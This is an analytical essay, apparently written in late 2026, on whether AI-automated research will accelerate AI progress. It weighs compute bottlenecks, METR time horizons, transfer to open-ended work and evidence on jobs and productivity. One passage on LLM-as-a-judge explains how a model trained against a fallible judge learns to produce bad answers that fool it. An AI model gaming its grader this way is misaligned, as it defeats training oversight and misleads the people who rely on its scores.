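If a company increases its research compute in proportion to the labour it gains from AI, AI labour accounts for 55 percent of their combined contribution to the acceleration and compute for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent this way attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, so AI no longer accounts for most of it. For AI to account for 80 percent of the combined contribution, compute must have grown much less than labour. If AI multiplied labour by 10, for example, research compute could have risen to only about twice its trend.

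The assumption that compute kept pace with labour favours Tadepalli's side. Extra chips are scarce, and a company that moves chips to research has to take them from customers or from training. Tadepalli acknowledges that a rising cost would increase AI's share of the credit, but calculates that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute for that share to reach 80 percent.

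Public accounts are consistent with Tadepalli's explanation but do not confirm it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that total spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Experiment compute probably grew very quickly too. But Tadepalli's explanation requires it to have grown faster than before, and a total that has been quadrupling every year does not show that.

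Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is consistent with the rival explanation, because Anthropic can avoid a shortage by giving its researchers more chips. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check how far METR's finding depends on a growing supply of compute. A company may face no bottleneck while its supply is growing but hit one soon after that growth stops.

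A loop that runs on software alone would have to continue without extra chips. If Anthropic needed the extra chips to double its pace, the past year was a weaker test of Davidson's second step than he assumed. One could reasonably credit AI with the past year's extra compute too, since the company added it because AI had made its researchers more productive, but that doesn't help predict what would happen without more chips.

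Tadepalli also doubts that labour has risen as much as Anthropic's staff report. In the same model, if AI made every researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few of its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply AI multiplies labour by about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

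Asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking for a multiple, because it makes them consider a real trade. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the answers leave out its benefit over having no AI. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

A strong feedback loop should help the company with the best internal AI pull away from its competitors. Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence against a strong loop, since many people had thought its internal models were weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This evidence is modest, because DeepMind may have caught up by other means, such as more computing power, and its competitors may still have a larger lead in models they have not released.

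### Algorithms that only help at large scale

Compute could also limit the loop because some algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, while others improve training by the same factor at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most past gains in pretraining efficiency to a few algorithms whose value grows with scale.

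The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer. The paper estimates how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

| Training compute (operations) | Advantage of the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 28 times |
| Scale of the original transformer in 2017 | 91 times (extrapolated) |

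The Chinchilla scaling laws also make almost no difference at 10<sup>20</sup> operations compared with the earlier rule for dividing a training budget, but they reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten or more at the scale of the largest models. Many smaller changes to the transformer gave a total gain of only 1.3 times when used together, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.5 times.

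Algorithmic progress looks much slower when compute is held fixed. With the actual growth in compute, the paper puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at about 21,400 times, a doubling roughly every 7 months. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the gain is only 155 times, a doubling about every 13 months, and most of it came from the switch to the transformer. A forecaster who uses the historical rate to predict a software-only explosion is therefore counting progress that partly depended on building more data centres.

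Forethought draws no firm conclusion about an explosion, because the argument could support either outcome. The slower rate at fixed compute suggests that AI researchers with no additional chips would make slower progress than the historical record implies. But past progress at 10<sup>18</sup> operations is a poor guide to how many algorithms remain to be found at 10<sup>27</sup>. If larger training runs make new algorithms available, today's scale may offer many that nobody could have found in 2017, and AI researchers might find them quickly.

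Most of this evidence concerns pretraining loss, but much recent progress came from reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it. But no one has measured this relationship clearly. Davidson takes METR's statement about bottlenecks as some evidence that a lack of larger training runs will not slow progress soon.

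### Records that would narrow the question

The most useful record would show what happens to research output when a company cuts a team's compute while AI labour is growing. This test distinguishes between the possible elasticities much better than the speed-up does. The table uses the same formula as before and shows how much output a team loses when its compute halves.

| Research labour | Loss if ε = 0.5 | Loss if ε = 1 | Loss if ε = 2 |
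|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 48% | 29% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 29% | 5% |

As AI adds labour, the loss from a given cut in compute grows if labour and compute are complements and shrinks if they are substitutes. To tell which they are, an outsider would only need to know whether the same cut caused a larger or smaller loss than it had a year earlier, not exactly how much labour AI had added.

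Companies already move chips between research teams and customers, so their logs probably record many cuts to research teams' compute. But managers tend to take chips from the projects they value least, which would make compute seem less important than it is. A company could avoid this by choosing teams at random, halving their experiment compute for three months and comparing the improvements they find with other teams'. This would be expensive, and some useful research takes longer than three months. But it would measure the disputed importance of compute more directly than 27 observations of company spending do.

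Spending records could also help if they separated the chips that run experiments from the chips that run AI researchers. The elasticity concerns the balance between these two uses. Chan and colleagues propose tracking capital's share of research costs, but in an automated lab capital includes both. Anthropic has published a first figure for AI-driven work alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that such work used about 12 percent of the company's research compute in one week of July. A series of these figures, alongside the results of that work, would be much more informative than a single week.

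A company could find out whether its progress depends on scale by testing its recent discoveries on models of several sizes. If most of the past year's gains are equally large in small and large models, progress could continue without larger training runs, but if they appear only in the largest models, a fixed supply of chips would seriously limit it. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have much of this information already.

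All these records come from labs where people still do much of the research and AI has multiplied labour by perhaps 1.3 to 12 times. An explosion would involve hundreds or thousands of times as much labour, and the elasticity might not stay the same. Much of the extra labour today goes into writing code and trying more ideas, which uses more compute. More capable AI might raise the elasticity by choosing its experiments so well that it needs fewer of them, or lower it by using up the improvements that researchers can find with small experiments, leaving only those that require large ones. A lab that repeated the compute test with each new model could notice a falling elasticity while overall progress was still accelerating, because each cut in compute would slow progress more than the last.

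## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Open-ended work is loosely specified and has no quick, automatic check. A company cannot hand all its research to AI until AI can also do the open-ended parts, such as choosing what to study. Even more of the work outside the labs is open-ended, which is one reason Tadepalli and others see a missing step between automated AI research and expertise in every field. If gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones, the steep trends of 2026 are a good guide to when AI will master both. If they don't, forecasts that extend those trends will be too early.

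### Why training favours tasks with a check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Training needs a great many scores, so grading has to be cheap, quick and accurate. For example, a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task that is hard to grade. Success there is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Even when a direction succeeds, it is hard to tell which of the many decisions along the way contributed.

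Human experts could do the grading, but if they charged, say, $100 per attempt, grading a million attempts would cost $100 million. Companies therefore often have one model grade another's work. Toner and colleagues report that AI researchers use this method, called LLM-as-a-judge, on a massive scale to filter training data, train models for safety and grade solutions.

A judge's mistakes do the most harm on tasks that a model is only beginning to learn. Suppose a judge approves every good answer but also 5 percent of bad ones:

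| How often the model gives a good answer | Share of approved answers that are bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

In the last row, five out of six rewards go to answers that fooled the judge, and the model learns to produce more like them. A stricter judge or starting with easier tasks would help. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on open-ended tasks, but how well it works depends on how accurately models can judge answers.

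### Why a lab is an easy case

AI companies' private data are most detailed on their own research, which is unusually well suited to AI. Nearly all of this research happens on computers, which record the code, experiments and results, so a company has many examples to train on. Success is often measurable, for example as a lower loss.

Researchers at the leading companies have two further advantages over a hospital or a law firm, both described by Toner and colleagues. They know their own models well, so they can choose and frame tasks to suit the models' strengths. AI research is also the use they know best, and they develop and test new models with it in mind.

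Even in these conditions, people have kept much of the open-ended work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

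OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with data on its agents' uneven performance. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Code is easier to test than most work, so ease of checking alone cannot explain this difference, and some checkable tasks are still too hard for the agents.

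### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for public models on new, longer tasks with checkable answers. METR's old tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, as METR had said since May in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On the new tasks, the best models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

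METR also gave models tasks that required judgment and were relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Neither task gives quick feedback. An evaluation can look sensible until someone runs it on several models and finds that it measures the wrong thing, and philosophers may never agree on whether an argument works.

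Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so models' weakness at it would delay the automation of AI research. Scoring arguments resembles what a judge model does during training, so if models score arguments worse than people do, a company that relies on them as judges will train their errors into the next model.

Models are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a model can presumably clear the bar without producing a useful design.

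It is hard to say whether that improvement was fast or slow. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear definition of success and a human completion time, and a rating such as "borderline" isn't a quantity that can double. Each new measurement also takes hours of work from expert graders, whose standards may change. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

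### A fixed gap or a slower trend

AI could be worse at open-ended work than at checkable tasks but improving at the same rate, or it could be improving more slowly. The second possibility would change timelines much more.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's original tasks as unrealistic, using METR's own published list of ways they differ from real work. The tasks involved no other agents, rarely penalised a single mistake, and usually took place in settings that changed only when the model acted. No model of the time succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Those models are now obsolete, but another of Witkin's objections still applies. METR timed people who were new to each task. On some problems from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. METR agrees that its task lengths are closest to the time a new hire or freelancer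 would need.

If the largest of these corrections, a factor of 18, applied to today's longest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to only an hour and a half of an experienced insider's work. Closing that gap would require just over four doublings, or 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the horizon for open-ended work doubled only once a year, closing it would take more than four years, and the benchmark horizon would be much longer by then.

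METR's doubling time has held up well to outside checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

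However, equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

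These checks all concern tasks that METR could score. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which is some evidence for a fixed gap. But METR can only calculate a time horizon for a field that has tasks with a clear definition of success. It also found that AI performed substantially worse when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

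Naam found a large gap between forecasts and real work inside AI companies. That gap may also be growing, which would point to a slower trend. Naam uses a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's internal figure for this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from the estimates Naam chose for comparison, which put the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours is for a 50 percent success rate, so the 80 percent horizon has to be shorter. Naam is therefore comparing company data with an extrapolation that exceeds METR's own results. The comparison is a fair criticism of forecasts that use the extrapolation, but it exaggerates the difference between benchmarks and real work. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection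 Naam discusses in an addendum.

Task length may be a poor measure of difficulty in real work. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents completed tasks of about 12 minutes 80 percent of the time. If Udinmwen's figures describe similar models, success falls only to 46 percent on tasks about fifteen times as long. Something besides length must cause many of the failures on the short tasks. METR saw a similar pattern on its own tasks with GPT-5, an older model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

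### Evidence that skills carry over

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

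The strongest evidence that AI has improved quickly at work without an automatic check is that Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as Opus 5.5. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, Fable 5.2 is only 2 points ahead, which is less than a month of progress at the recent pace. A sceptic who expects benchmark scores to improve faster than real work would have predicted a large gain on the index and a small one on the projects.

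But freelance projects are among the easier kinds of open-ended work to hand over. The client can describe the job to a stranger, and evaluators can compare the finished products. The index leaves out work whose quality becomes clear only years later and work that depends on knowing an organisation and its people. The score also doesn't show how the models improved. If companies trained them on thousands of similar projects, the gain came from direct practice, and skill at code and mathematics may have carried over very little.

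TasteVal, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), measures scientific judgment more directly. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a model or a person designs experiments and draws conclusions. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill makes little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so AI probably matched the best human attempts around June 2026.

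The result counts against the view that AI can learn only what a computer can grade. It also bears on the shortage of compute, because a researcher who gets more from each experiment needs fewer chips. But someone else chose the eight research questions, and all of them came from the field that labs know best. Comparing efficiency also requires a common measure of what each attempt achieved, which much open-ended work lacks.

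TasteVal and METR's update tested different kinds of judgment, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Someone choosing the next experiment soon sees its result and can adjust, while someone designing an evaluation may have to wait months to learn whether it was any good. If speed of feedback explains the difference, AI could take over running experiments day to day well before it can set a research agenda.

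### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared trends on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and testing how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the public capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on these three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

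The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML also requires code, but it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. If reinforcement learning had improved models equally at everything, their progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a year of results predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration.

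METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public discoveries instead of test scores. By August, people were finding software vulnerabilities at a sharply faster rate than before, and mathematical results at a somewhat faster rate. Optimisations showed no dramatic acceleration. The vulnerability finding fits the idea that checkable work speeds up first, since a researcher can quickly test whether an attack works. But a computer can check an optimisation too, so being quick to check is evidently not enough for work to speed up. AI companies may also have found many optimisations and kept them secret, which METR considers quite plausible. The note predates the autumn's run of AI proofs, so its finding on mathematics is out of date.

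### Few examples and slow experiments

The deeper dispute is about how AI would learn a field that offers few examples and slow feedback. The answer depends on sample efficiency and the need for serial experiments, the two quantities that Toner and colleagues identified.

Suppose a profession produces 500 well-documented cases a year, and a model needs 50,000 to match an expert (both numbers are invented). Collecting them would take a century. If better algorithms made the model 100 times as sample-efficient, it would need only 500 cases, or one year's worth. People who expect rapid transfer think automated AI research could find such improvements, or that a model will need few examples from a new field once it has mastered many others.

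With serial experiments, the limit is time instead of data:

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + trial time)

If a problem takes 20 rounds, each with three months of thought and a six-month trial, the total is 15 years. An AI that thought instantly would still need 10 years. Choosing more informative trials would save more time. If that cut the number of rounds to 8, the same AI would finish in 4 years. TasteVal suggests that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, but only in a field where researchers can run many of them quickly on a computer.

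A lab can measure sample efficiency in any field for which it has data by counting how many examples its models need to learn. But it cannot tell from its records how many rounds of trials a new drug or a new kind of factory will take.

### What a lab could test in private

A lab could measure transfer by deliberately withholding a field from reinforcement learning. It would train copies of one model in different ways and compare them on the withheld field. With invented scores for tax law, the results might look like this:

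| Training after pretraining | Score on tax-law tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Code and mathematics only | 32% |
| Code, mathematics and tax law | 60% |

The model gains 40 points when it trains on code, mathematics and tax law. Training on code and mathematics alone gives 12 of those points, or 30 percent. If this share rose with each new generation of models, that would be strong evidence that AI was learning more general skills. A low, unchanging share would suggest that labs must train for each field separately. To measure sample efficiency directly, the lab could also give the first two copies a few tax-law examples and see whether the second learned faster.

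Outsiders could run a small version of this experiment on open-weight models, but only a lab can run it on the best models with full knowledge of their earlier training. The experiment still has weaknesses, since pretraining text already includes a good deal of tax law, experts would have to grade the answers, and small models might transfer less of what they learn than large ones. Companies would probably withhold a field only from experimental copies, because they have a commercial reason to train their main models on every valuable field.

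If Anthropic disclosed how much of Fable 5.2's training involved work like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, outsiders could judge whether the jump from 21 to 41 percent on the index was evidence that skills carry over from checkable tasks or came from training on similar projects.

### Field trials with outside professionals

In any private test, the lab chooses the tasks and has to write them down in a form that a model can attempt. That removes much of what makes work open-ended, such as a client who doesn't yet know what they want. Public trials with professionals outside the AI industry would keep these features. Lawyers, engineers or accountants could bring cases from their own jobs, and the organisers could randomly assign each case to a professional, an AI system or both. Other professionals would grade the results without knowing who produced them. The organisers could then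 follow the cases long enough to see, for example, whether a contract led to a dispute.

Forecasters would learn more from such a trial than from another success inside a lab. People who expect broad transfer and people who doubt it can both explain why AI does well at AI research, so success there has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But they should make quite different predictions about an accountant's messiest cases. If the organisers registered the fields and grading rules in advance, neither side could dismiss the tasks as too easy or too strange. The results would show whether AI can do the work, but not whether firms will adopt it.

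The main difficulty is that models improve while a trial is running. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the models tested in a nine-month trial will be two and a half doublings behind the best by the time it ends. Organisers could keep the cases confidential, give them to each new model, and mix some old answers in with the new ones to check that the graders' standards had not changed. They would get new grades within weeks but would still have to wait to see how the work turned out.

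## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Even if AI passed a trial set by lawyers and accountants, their firms would still have to adopt it. Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology into use across firms and occupations. The speed of diffusion directly affects any timeline defined by output, jobs or growth, but not one defined by ability alone, such as a forecast for TED-AI.

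Lifland and colleagues make their forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so slow adoption wouldn't prove them wrong. Adoption still affects their dates indirectly, because one of their three methods for dating the Automated Coder extrapolates company revenue. If customers adopted AI slowly for reasons unrelated to its ability, that method would give too late a date.

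### What usage logs and revenue show

AI companies can see what their customers ask for almost in real time, long before statistical agencies collect survey data. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent.

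The logs also show how much people delegate. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate even more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77 percent of this use followed automation patterns.

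It is much harder to tell from the logs what the work is worth. Anthropic compared the number of tokens used in conversations with the wages of people who normally do those tasks. Marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks use only a twentieth as many. In January, Anthropic (2026) had introduced measures of how complex each task was and whether Claude succeeded, but it obtained them by asking Claude about the transcripts. Claude can judge from a transcript whether a contract looks complete, but it can't tell what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone signed the contract.

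These invented examples show where a lab's view of a customer ends:

| What the lab records | What it does not know |
|---|---|
| An agent drafted 500 contracts | Whether the firm used them, and whether they were better than its old ones |
| The firm's bill doubled | What the firm would have produced without AI |
| Staff began delegating whole tasks | How managers changed people's jobs |
| The firm stopped using the product | Whether it gave up on AI or went to a competitor |

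Anthropic tried to fill some of these gaps by surveying about 9,700 users and linking their answers to samples of their sessions. Most reported gains in speed (86 percent), scope (82 percent) and quality (69 percent). But they were regular Claude users, and about 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of US employment, so their answers are weak evidence about a typical worker. They also thought AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's usage measure for their occupations implied. Anthropic concluded that "usage data only carries so much information" and that AI's effects would show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in its logs.

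Revenue is evidence that customers expect a benefit. A firm that keeps paying $1,000 a month presumably thinks AI is worth at least that much. But revenue doesn't measure the benefit the firm actually gets. A lab receives the same $1,000 from a firm that has replaced a $5,000 contractor with AI as from one that uses AI to produce reports nobody reads, at least until the second firm notices that the reports go unread.

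*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's interactive model of the US economy in 2030, has separate inputs for how capable AI will be and how extensively firms will use it. In scenarios with growth up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. Job prospects and wages for knowledge workers suffer only in scenarios with faster growth than any in history. Even if a lab knew exactly how capable its models will be in 2030, it would still have to guess how extensively firms will use them.

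### What slows adoption inside a firm

An insurer that wants AI to settle claims first has to connect the AI to its policy records, claims history and payment system. These may be decades old and list the same customer under different spellings. Employees can use a chatbot without this integration, but it can't settle a claim without access to the policy.

French firms' use of AI depends heavily on how much integration it requires. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, found that 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only about a third used predictive AI, the older kind that forecasts demand or flags fraud. Predictive AI often requires structured data and closer integration with a firm's systems. Among firms with 1,000 or more employees, 60 percent used it.

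Liability also slows adoption. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may sue the insurer. Until the insurer trusts that the AI's error rate is low enough, and can show a court or regulator why, it will pay someone to check the decisions, which uses up part of the time the AI saved.

The insurer also has to make what economists call complementary investments, such as new software, training and different job descriptions, for the AI to be useful. Statistics Canada (2026) associated the productivity boost at Canadian firms that adopt AI with investment in innovation and broad digital transformation. This does not prove that the investment helped AI raise productivity, since well-run firms may invest more and also be more productive for other reasons. But it fits the interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), where customers said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising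 roles and workplaces around AI.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from AI, because some tasks stay as slow as before. Economists call this the weak-link effect. Suppose a large insurance claim takes 40 hours of work, half of it paperwork and half site visits and negotiation. Even if AI did the paperwork instantly, the claim would still take 20 hours.

| Change | Hours per claim | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
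| No AI | 40 | 1 |
| Paperwork goes 10 times faster | 22 | 1.8 times |
| The same, plus 5 hours of human checking | 27 | 1.5 times |
| Paperwork goes 100 times faster | 20.2 | 2.0 times |
| Paperwork and half of the other work go 10 times faster | 13 | 3.1 times |

Making AI another ten times faster at the paperwork saves less than two more hours, while extending it to half of the remaining work saves nine hours. A forecast of economic effects therefore depends more on how many kinds of task AI can do than on how much it improves at those it already does well. A lab can measure both, but only for tasks it knows about, and the task that limits a firm's output may be one that nobody has written down.

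### The weak link at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company also wrote more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

But people could not keep up with the agents. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

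Few firms know AI better than Anthropic or have a stronger reason to use it, so most others will probably also be limited by human attention. The limit may not be permanent, though. Anthropic's employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which would let one person supervise more of them. The company's output also kept rising while human attention was the bottleneck, so such a limit can slow the gains from AI without stopping them.

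### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment across the groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

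The sample showed no broad loss of jobs. Total employment grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

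Firms mostly hired fewer of these young workers rather than dismissing more, so the 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer also widens the gap, because programming has one fewer worker and nursing has one more, while total employment stays the same. Across all occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 percent lower than in November 2022.

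Whether AI caused the gap is still disputed. In January, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed, responding to an earlier version of the study. The August revision addresses several rival explanations. The gap remains when technology firms or computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines also appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that would not be expected from interest rates alone.

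Other results weaken the case that AI is the cause, or at least that its effect is large. The economists' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. It presents the findings as descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. The study is good evidence that young people in these occupations are faring worse, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

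### Canada and the hiring that never happened

Canadian data show less sign of an AI effect. Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Coding jobs grew about as fast as others, but the gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated. Employment trends differed by age in both countries, though Canada's young workers were struggling in general. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a newer Statistics Canada study that reached that conclusion.

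An early effect of AI on employment is more likely to show up in hiring than in layoffs. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding work in them. Workers in those occupations left or lost their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. AI can't explain all of the rise, since the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

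Anthropic's 66 interviews at 58 US customers for *Working with AI* show the same pattern. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed.

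These interviews include managers' accounts of what their companies would have done without AI, which payroll records lack. But managers may attribute a hiring freeze to AI when they wanted one anyway. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic chose the companies for range, not to represent the economy. It also reports that the cuts first affected contractors, especially those abroad, whom US employment statistics would miss.

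### Productivity gains so far

People report gains from AI much more often than firms do. In a survey of Claude users, 86 percent said they worked faster, while Genre and Parpais found that 31 percent of French firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains. The firms with gains made up about a fifth of all firms covered. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026 and weighted the answers to represent sectors that make up roughly half of the French economy.

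The two groups are very different, which partly explains the gap between 86 and 31 percent. But the weak-link effect would produce a gap too, because an employee can draft a report twice as fast without the firm serving any more customers. Most French firms were also using generative AI only experimentally or to a limited extent, and 38 percent named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. Genre and Parpais conclude that adopting AI is now less of a challenge than using it to improve how firms are organised. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

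Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of AI's effect on whole economies. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, a Canadian analysis, cites TD Bank's finding that AI adoption had no significant effect on productivity or employment over three years. It also cites Statistics Canada's finding that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

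Real gains from AI could be hard to find in economic data. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on 10 percent of an economy's work, it saves 3 percent of all working hours. Spread over three years, that is about 1 percent a year, which a recession, a trade dispute or a revision to the data could easily hide.

The studies also describe the effects of older AI. At a doubling every 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would have doubled about twice between the end of the French survey and December. Payroll data that end in June can't reflect the effects of models released in the autumn.

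### If AI could handle its own adoption

All the delays at the insurer arise because people have to fit the AI into the firm. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself, such as cleaning the records, connecting the old systems, testing its own decisions against past claims and training the staff. No earlier technology could do this. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, which took decades, so that history may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

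The weak-link effect would also fade as AI did more of the work, so most of the gain would come late. An AI that worked 10 times faster would speed up the whole claim 5.3 times if it did 90 percent of the work, and 10 times if it did everything. Both camps should therefore expect small effects when half the work is automated. Flat productivity in 2026 is about equally likely under either view, so it is almost no evidence against rapid change later.

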